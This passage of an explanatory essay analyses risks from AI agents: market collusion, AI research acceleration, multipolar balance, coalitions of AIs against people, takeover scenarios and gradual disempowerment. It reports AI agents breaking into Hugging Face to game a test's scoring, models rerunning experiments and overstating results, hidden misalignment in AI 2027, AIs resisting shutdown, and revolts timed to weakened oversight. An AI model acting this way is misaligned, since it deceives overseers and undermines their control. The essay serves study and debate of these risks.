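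His main example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The experts later worked out why the move was good, and the asymmetry disappeared. In a financial market, such an explanation might come too late to be useful.

People would learn less about the world from prices if agents traded for reasons that nobody could reconstruct. When the price of wheat rises, a trader may infer that others have heard about a bad harvest. That inference depends on knowing roughly how other traders respond to news. If such agents are trading, the rise might reflect a bad harvest, an updated model or an attempt to manipulate the market. Human traders would be reluctant to bet against a price movement they could not explain, so prices could swing further before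 anyone did. The market would also be less liquid, meaning it would be harder to buy or sell without moving the price.

In simulations by Dou (2025), AI traders learned to collude, which made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. However, a speaker at an Atlanta Fed policy session (2026) pointed out that AI also makes financial information cheaper to produce and gives investors more precise signals about companies' future earnings, which should make prices more informative. Which effect is larger depends on whether people can still interpret prices once agents do most of the trading.

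Central banks would have a similar problem. They announce how they expect to set interest rates so that investors can plan, and they study bond prices to learn what investors expect. Agents could analyse every speech and past decision a central bank has made, while the bank would learn less from prices set by agents. According to the journalist Ann Saphir, Brunnermeier argued that AI could predict central bankers' decisions almost with certainty before they made them.

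Traders could use such predictions to profit from rescues. Suppose a central bank usually buys bonds when a sudden fall in their price threatens the banking system. Agents could borrow heavily to buy bonds, keep the profits in good years and expect the central bank to limit their losses in bad ones. Human investors already do this. Brunnermeier worries that agents could even engineer a crisis that the central bank would recognise as a trap only afterwards.

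He argues that detailed rules would give agents more to exploit, and that deliberate vagueness would no longer protect a central bank because agents could infer its habits. The bank might need simpler and stricter rules, or choices that were truly random within announced limits. These would work less well in normal times, since a simple rule treats careful and reckless investors alike.

Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. Central banks can use AI too, although he expects private traders' agents to keep an advantage. That advantage is less certain if most traders are agents, because an agent that predicts people well may still misread other agents. Brunnermeier acknowledges that two AI traders could be equally unable to understand each other. The central bank would then be at less of a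 disadvantage, but the market would be no easier to understand.

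## Whether a balance among many agents would hold

Agents that collude or destabilise a market can do great damage, but people can usually recover if nobody has taken control of the whole system. An economy of agents may be multipolar, meaning that several actors hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Some writers think this would make it safer than a world with one dominant AI. Their argument combines three claims:

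- No actor gets far enough ahead to dominate the others.
- Agents do not combine against people.
- Shared institutions such as property and contract are worth more to each agent than anything it could gain by breaking them.

### The case for safety in numbers

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a hundred AIs survive side by side, about ten of them will share humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the second case, with ten powerful advocates. Even AIs with other values might want people as allies, much as large states seek alliances with small ones.

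This calculation assumes that the AIs' values are independent. If all hundred descend from one model and inherit its values, the gamble is the same as with a single AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, a danger that a single ruler would not pose. They tentatively conclude that many AIs would still be safer.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives a reason why powerful AIs might leave people's property alone. The emulations he describes use the same courts and property rights with each other as with biological humans, so seizing humans' savings would weaken the rules that protect the emulations' own property. Similarly, workers today could rob retirees, but they rarely do.

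Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, support a similar argument with game theory. Under current law, an AI system is the property of its developer. A developer whose system shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable AI that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The numbers below are illustrative:

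| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3 points each | AI 0, people 4 |
| AI attacks | AI 4, people 0 | 1 point each |

Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down would be hard to believe, since people could break it later. Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victim of a breach would not be left to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, and either side would lose all future deals if it attacked.

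If future trade is worth ten points to each side, keeping the peace with a peaceful partner pays 13 points, while attacking still pays 4. However, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 point instead of 0. If *T* is the value of future trade and *p* is the chance that the other side attacks, then keeping the peace pays when

(T − 1) × (1 − p) > p

When trade is worth ten points, peace is the better choice as long as the chance of an attack is below 90%, but that limit falls to 50% when trade is worth only two. The argument therefore depends on people continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to be true for a long time, because even an AI that is better than people at every task may prefer to buy some work from them and spend its own time on more valuable tasks.

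### How much a lead is worth

Hanson argued that a project could dominate only by out-innovating the rest of the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that a project could keep its own discoveries secret and use everyone else's public ones. It would then have more ideas available than any rival, even if the others together discovered far more than it did.

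Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading power could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough for such a conquest. He saw no reason why spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

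He later withdrew a central step of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. The difference matters because the value of a lead depends on how fast capability is growing:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | A six-month lead is worth a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
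| 6 months | 2 |
| 2 months | 8 |

The leader's advantage grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 8 only if it stays six months ahead as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks. In the extreme case, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 1.4, and its six-month lead shrinks to one month by the time capability doubles every two months.

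The outcome therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo still thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that such a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat it in a war.

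Even a factor of eight might not be decisive. It amounts to three doublings of effective compute, and Davidson's best guess was that a whole takeoff requires about 13, a 10,000-fold increase. It could matter much more if one of those three doublings brought an ability that rivals had no defence against.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

In an intelligence explosion, a developer would run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers to build the next one, and capability could start doubling every two months instead of every year. Progress would keep speeding up if each new model made research easier by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

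Three bottlenecks could slow this loop. Training a better model takes computing power, which a company cannot increase just by writing better software. Testing research ideas also takes time, since an experiment may run for a week even if an AI writes the code in a minute. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and these would limit the overall gain, as they do in Davidson's model.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four through software alone would require three units from software. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the total, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

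Cotra then assumes, in a simple model, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

A company would therefore need nine times as much labour to triple software progress with the same computers. It would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up that pace would take still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old speed. The bottlenecks are severe in this model, but a large enough increase in labour can overcome them.

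### AI research by AI in 2026

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents were completing more research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day.

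People still made most of the important choices. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were already working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but that high-level planning was a minimal part of what they did. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expected that computing power and the tasks hardest to automate would become the main limits on progress.

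*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each of the two had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results.

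The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still could not fully match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

AI agents did better at research in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of a smaller model. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. However, the two studies set different standards, because Chen and colleagues gave each person at most eight hours, while Epoch compared its agents with a finished research paper. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that existing tests could measure.

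METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure the overall effect on one company, Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a general index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw signs that it might soon.

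These findings are compatible with Epoch's, because AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the important ideas. A self-sustaining explosion would need AI to supply those ideas too, or to speed up everything else so much that relying on people for ideas no longer held research back. The findings may also differ because Epoch's main test used models that were no longer the latest, while METR had data on unreleased ones.

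Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

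Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also relies on evidence that outsiders have not seen. In September, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI would increasingly drive its own development. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, so he was not simply promoting the company's product. The essay is evidence of what a well-informed insider expects, but he does not identify which bottlenecks OpenAI has overcome.

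### Stronger systems inside companies

A company can use a model for its own research long before selling it. The company may still be testing whether the model is safe, or the model may be too expensive to run for customers. The company may also fear that competitors will train their own models on the model's outputs. In the meantime, it can sell a weaker model, and most economists, regulators and customers will see only that one.

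Like a lead over a rival, this delay creates a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If a company releases its models six months after it starts using them, and capability doubles every year, its internal systems are 1.4 times as capable as its public ones. If capability starts doubling every two months, the same delay makes them eight times as capable. Products would still improve, but the public would see each improvement six months late, when the company's own systems were already far ahead.

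Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The continuing acceleration is clear only when METR's data on unreleased models are included.

Companies can also pull ahead by using the same tools more heavily than their customers do. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that the typical user in the company's research department produced 56 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that Codex accounted for 99.8% of the AI text that OpenAI's employees generated. Most American employees, by contrast, do not use AI every day.

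AI could therefore appear to outsiders to be spreading gradually through the economy while one company was going through an intelligence explosion. Adoption surveys would not reveal it, because they count how many firms use AI, and the company would be only one of them. But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that could pay for more chips, and its rivals can win customers by releasing theirs. Employees can also leave or talk, and outside evaluators such as METR can report at least part of what they see.

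### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario in which this happens. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. In early 2027 it does not release its best model, Agent-2, and China steals a copy. By summer the public can use a small version of Agent-3, but within months OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person but is misaligned and hides it.

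After the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee continues because China is only months behind, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain returns to an older, more transparent kind of model and solves the problem, but a few people end up with enormous power. Although the world has many companies and two rival superpowers throughout, and millions of people use AI agents at work, the events that matter most happen inside one company.

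*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast. When it was published, 2027 was the most likely year in its authors' forecasts, although their median estimates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July.

In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. This is much sooner than they forecast in August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

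They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later. This is consistent with the lower score that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the scenario earlier in the year, because that score combined many kinds of prediction. But the new forecast does not independently confirm METR's finding, and it would be considerably weaker if Anthropic turned out to be unusual or if the faster progress had other causes.

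### Whether agents would combine against people

Even if no agent could dominate alone, a group of them might. In a discussion below his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems abandoning their human principals and forming a coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans". Agents with similar training might predict each other easily. They can also exchange long messages far faster than people can read them, and might all want to avoid shutdown or changes to their goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already organised themselves on a large scale without permission.

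AIs with different aims could still combine against humanity. Suppose two groups of AIs and humanity each control a third of the world's resources, and any two can overpower the third. If the two AI groups combine and split humanity's share, each ends up with half. But people could offer either group the same deal against the other. The AIs' choice of partner would depend partly on whom they could trust, and an AI might find another AI's promises easier to check than a government's.

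Once people had lost their share, the stronger of the two AI groups could turn on the weaker one. A group that foresaw this might prefer to keep people as a potential ally, along with the courts and property rights that protect all three. It would lose this reason if the two groups could bind themselves to a bargain. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs do this by jointly designing a successor that serves them both, which their governments believe will enforce a peace treaty.

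A common reply is that agents working for rival principals can expose one another. If a supplier's agent offers a hospital's purchasing agent a secret deal at the hospital's expense, the purchasing agent can report it. A large conspiracy needs every member to stay silent. Suppose 200 agents know about a plot and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is

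1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If all 200 are copies of one model and respond alike, the chance is only 2%. If they run on four models, and all copies of each model respond alike, it is about 8%. So having different principals is not enough. The agents also need training different enough that some will refuse to take part, and somebody has to be able to understand and check their reports.

Contract and property rights could make agents more willing to report each other. An agent that could own property could be rewarded for exposing a plot and would have something to lose by joining one. But the same rights could make a plot easier to finance, because agents would have more resources to offer their fellow conspirators.

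Agents could also recruit people. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. A coalition of agents might therefore include companies or governments that hoped to gain from it, which would put people on both sides of the conflict.

### Arms races and technologies that favour attackers

Trade keeps the peace only if a potential attacker would gain less from attacking than it would lose in trade. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why economically connected countries fight less, but Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. A state may attack a major trading partner if it thinks that waiting would leave it defenceless.

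Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the decision as a race between attack and defence. The first highly capable AI starts preparing an attack as soon as it can, and the second starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same level later. The first one wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. If the second AI is 10 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25, in time to stop the attack. If it is 90 days behind, its defence is not ready until day 105. The formula does not include the length of the takeoff, because both AIs go through it. In this model, a slow takeoff therefore protects against the attack only if it also shortens the lag or gives the second AI a faster defence.

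Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag probably lasts months, while attack and defence take days. In their model, the chance that one AI ends up dominating everyone is then at least 92%. But the model assumes that the first AI always attacks, that an undefended rival always loses, and that the two cannot negotiate. It also leaves out defences prepared in advance, such as nuclear submarines, which could let a country retaliate even if it had no advanced AI.

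Cybersecurity is the clearest current example of how AI could help attackers. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that there is only a narrow window to use the best available models to secure critical systems. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberweapons among the ways AI could give one side military dominance. A country that believes its rival is about to obtain such a weapon has a reason to attack first or rush to build its own.

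Defence can drive the same race. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. A rival cannot easily tell whether a more capable model is for defence or attack, so it has to respond by improving its own. Each side then has less time to find out whether its systems are safe. This competition stops either side from dominating, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will lose control of its AI.

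Some weapons would be dangerous even if they gave nobody a lasting advantage. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people without putting its maker in charge of anything. Suppose 2,000 independent groups could each make one, and each has a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

With only two such groups, it would be about 0.2%. Having many powerful actors makes it harder for any one of them to take over, but it also means that more actors could cause a catastrophe. Even if most of them valued trade and obeyed the law, people would still need defences against a weapon like this in case one of them did not.

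## How people could lose control without a takeover

People could lose control of their future even if no person or AI attacks them or seizes power, if the companies and governments they depend on gradually stop responding to them. Accounts of how this could happen differ mainly in how flawed they assume the AI agents are. Some require AI systems that only appear to do what their principals want. In the most disputed version, people lose control even though every agent is loyal to its principal.

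### Christiano's two failures

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what he expects if developers do not solve intent alignment. Its first part starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. Its chief can lower the count by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. Trial and error will find whatever lowers the count, and AI makes it possible to try far more strategies.

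At first, people notice such problems and improve the measure, perhaps by also asking residents whether they feel safe. A more capable system then learns to make residents feel safe, for example by hiding the police's failures. Eventually choosing good measures becomes too complicated for people, so they leave it to AI systems that are also trained on something measurable. Meanwhile, companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who want to improve the world rely on advisers who only persuade them that they have.

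In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", he expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a while, and countries that slowed down would fall behind.

The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system has a reason to score well, because developers deploy the systems that do, so tests may fail to distinguish it from a system whose only goal is to do its job. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default.

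These systems would behave well as long as people could recover from a revolt. Suppose a system values its present position at 20 points and a successful revolt at 100. If people have a 98% chance of defeating it, attempting a revolt is worth only 2 points. Suppose that chance falls by two percentage points a year, as armies, power grids and governments come to depend on AI. For nine years the system has no reason to revolt. In the tenth year people's chance of winning is 78% and attempting a revolt is worth 22 points, so every system with the same values has a reason to revolt at the same time.

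Christiano thinks the trigger would probably be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and disrupt others, leading to a correlated failure too large to recover from. The slow process would then end suddenly, after years of smooth progress that gave little warning. If people had handled every small failure well, they might not have had a medium-sized one to alarm them.

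The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored are a small but real example of the first problem. They are weaker evidence for the second, because they seem to have been trying to get a better score rather than lasting influence.

### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells the story of a "production web". Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other because they can make deals without waiting for people. Eventually builders, utilities, robot factories and suppliers of materials form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.

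People benefit at first, because the web of companies sells them cheap goods. The low prices also make it hard to bring a case under competition law, which mainly depends on showing harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web too heavily to shut it down. It keeps expanding and gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

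Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and regulators who demand detailed reports. In the last version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops on the way, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company would leave a gap for another to fill.

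Christiano objected that the story does not explain why a loyal company would behave this way. A company can compete as hard as its rivals and still pay the proceeds to its shareholders, who need air and water. If food were running short, a loyal AI chief executive would try to secure some, and would have warned the board long before. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

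In Critch's answer, the AI chief executive meets with the board to check its plans. Each meeting slows the company down, so the board asks for fewer, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch also argued that small imperfections add up. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that a million decisions are all correct is practically zero. This matters less if people can correct mistakes along the way.

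Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. So he and Critch disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means. They also disagreed about research priorities. Christiano wanted researchers to make agents loyal, while Critch wanted more of them to study how the agents' principals could reach agreements.

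### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over all three through step-by-step replacement of people by AI. Wilbin, who interviewed the paper's co-author David Duvenaud in August 2025, describes people losing control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". The argument has roughly five premises:

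1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, spending and cooperation.
2. AI can take over these roles, which removes the dependence.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people.
4. Once the dependence has gone, property, votes and other formal rights are not enough to keep institutions serving people.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other.

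Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live well but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

### Whether institutions need people

About 60% of American output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments' need for people helped produce democracy in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had invested in education to build productive economies.

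Rentier states, which live largely on revenue from oil or other resources, are the closest existing examples of governments that do not need their citizens' taxes. Such governments have less reason to listen to their citizens, and they can use the resource revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, other governments could end up in the same position.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Citizens of those two countries have benefited from oil money but have little say in government, so both countries are better examples of the milder kind of disempowerment.

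The obvious counterexample is Norway, a resource-rich democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens (*Resolving the automation paradox*, 2026). However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its people to work and pay taxes. It shows that good institutions can survive a large resource income, but not whether they would survive if the government hardly needed its people's work or taxes. Historical evidence therefore supports the first premise, although oil states differ from other countries in many ways.

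There is less evidence for the second premise. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both, but current agents still fail at many jobs, and people may keep some work even if AI could do it better. Wage data will not quickly show whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. In a model they adapt from other economists, wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before full automation. *Resolving the automation paradox* shows that wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls.

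### Property and votes

People could lose their wages and still keep their economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, Davidson points out that people own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, companies can keep adding copies until wages fall to the cost of running a copy, and governments can tax anything above that. Davidson accepts that most people own little capital and might end up with little power, but a few people would then hold that power, so humanity as a whole would not have lost it.

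Kulveit replied that wealth is hard to keep during a technological upheaval. The English landed aristocracy was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The largest gains may also go to companies that most people cannot invest in. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But such rules would restrict AIs that invest at least as much as they restrict people, so they help explain why most people might fall behind but not why everyone would.

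Owning a company also does not ensure that it acts in its owners' interests. A manufacturer can raise its share price by polluting the water its shareholders drink.

Property also depends on a state that protects it. If a government seizes a worker's savings, the worker can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments cannot if the government cuts those off. Richard Ngo makes this point more generally in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026). He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Economists usually ask what people gain while everyone keeps trading, but political power depends on what each side could do to the other in the worst case.

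Ngo gives the example of American companies that saved money by moving production to China. Most American military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. War would hurt both countries because they trade with each other, but Ngo thinks the United States gave up more of its ability to manage alone. People who lived on income from AI could similarly be rich while the arrangement lasted but helpless if it ended. Ngo argues from examples and does not measure how often efficiency creates this kind of dependence. He also acknowledges that forecasters who think like economists predicted well how widely AI would spread and how much investment it would attract.

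People might also keep their votes and official positions after these stop giving them power. Kulveit gives the example of Britain, where officials collect taxes in the name of a king who no longer decides how to spend them. But English kings lost their power amid open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne. This history fits a violent takeover, or a surrender to avoid one, at least as well as it fits a gradual loss of power.

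Kulveit also argues that a government's AI could turn the country into a dictatorship if it served the president personally. If it instead served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. Davidson asks why those leaders would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions.

### Honest advisers

Davidson's case depends heavily on the advice AI could give to people in power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important governments. If alignment were solved, each of them could ask a truthful, superintelligent AI whether current policies would lead them to lose power, and they would have strong reason to act on the answer.

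Ordinary citizens could have AI representatives too. Kulveit thinks this would help but would not be enough, because companies and states could afford better ones. A clever person who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit its expensive lawyers, who are still human. A cheap personal model would have less chance against the best model a company could buy. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and apparently did not notice. A company's agents can also share information and follow one plan, while the agents of a million citizens have many different aims. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state that protected their influence.

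This reply is stronger for citizens than for presidents and chief executives, who would have the best advisers available. So it supports Davidson's worry about a powerful few more than it supports the claim that everyone would lose control.

Even an adviser that gives good advice can make people less able to manage without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this formally. It compares what someone could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve later, judging both by their original goals:

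disempowerment = value achievable alone at the start − expected value achieved later

A helpful adviser can make this number negative, which means that the person is better off. But under the model's assumptions, the more the person relies on the adviser's messages, the worse the outcome they could secure without them. In a hypothetical case, someone who could once have secured 100 points alone might now receive 130 with the adviser's help but only 60 without it. Their fallback has worsened even though their goals have not changed. This mathematical result does not show how strong the effect is in real life.

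### Loyal agents and a result nobody wants

Suppose twenty hospital groups rely on agents for purchasing and staffing. Each still pays $5 million a year for a team of people who could do this work themselves. Each team could also help the other groups in an emergency, so it is worth $1 million a year to each of the twenty groups, including its own.

| Teams that remain | Yearly gain for a group with a team | Yearly gain for a group without one |
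|---|---|---|
| All 20 | $15 million | – |
| 19 | $14 million | $19 million |
| 1 | −$4 million | $1 million |
| None | – | $0 |

A group that closes its team saves $5 million and loses $1 million, so it gains $4 million whatever the others do. Each board asks its agent for advice, and the agents answer that closing the team will save money, but that every group will be $15 million a year worse off if they all close their teams. The boards believe them and close the teams anyway, so every group ends up worse off even though no agent has lied, made a mistake or disobeyed.

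If there are *n* groups, and a team costs *c* and is worth *b* to each group, this problem arises when

b < c < n × b

The first inequality gives each group a reason to close its team, but the second means every group would be better off if they all kept theirs.

The groups could solve the problem with an agreement, so the bad result also requires coordination to be expensive or unreliable. At least one of these conditions must hold:

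coordination cost per group > n × b − c

chance of detection × penalty < c − b

Here, negotiating and policing the agreement would have to cost each group more than $15 million a year, or the expected penalty for breaking it would have to be less than $4 million. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty below $8 million would be too small to deter them.

Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because few companies and countries lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and truthful AI could help negotiate and monitor agreements. The parties would also deal with each other repeatedly, so they could punish cheating as the two glove suppliers did, although this becomes harder with more parties.

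In the hospital example, a law requiring every group to keep a team might be enough. But no government can pass such a law for the whole world, and competing countries may each fear that the others will cheat. Competition law can also stop companies from making agreements with rivals. Even parties that want an agreement may fail to reach one because they cannot decide how to divide the gains.

Delay can make the loss permanent. If the experienced staff have retired, a new team might cost $25 million a year. That is more than the $20 million it was worth to all the groups together, so even perfect coordination would not bring the teams back.

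The hospital groups lose a safeguard, which is much less serious than humanity losing control. Losing control would require similar failures across most important institutions, including governments that could otherwise repair the damage. Leaders would also have to keep failing to cooperate when their own survival was at stake. Their record on this is mixed, since the superpowers have avoided nuclear war but have done much less to limit climate change.

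The third premise also depends on whether keeping people in charge has a continuing cost. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size, and only one insists on human control. If control costs that company a tenth of its resources once, and both then grow equally fast, it remains 90% as large as its rival. But if control reduces its growth from 30% to 25% a year, after 50 years it is only 14% as large:

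(1.25 ÷ 1.30)^50 ≈ 0.14

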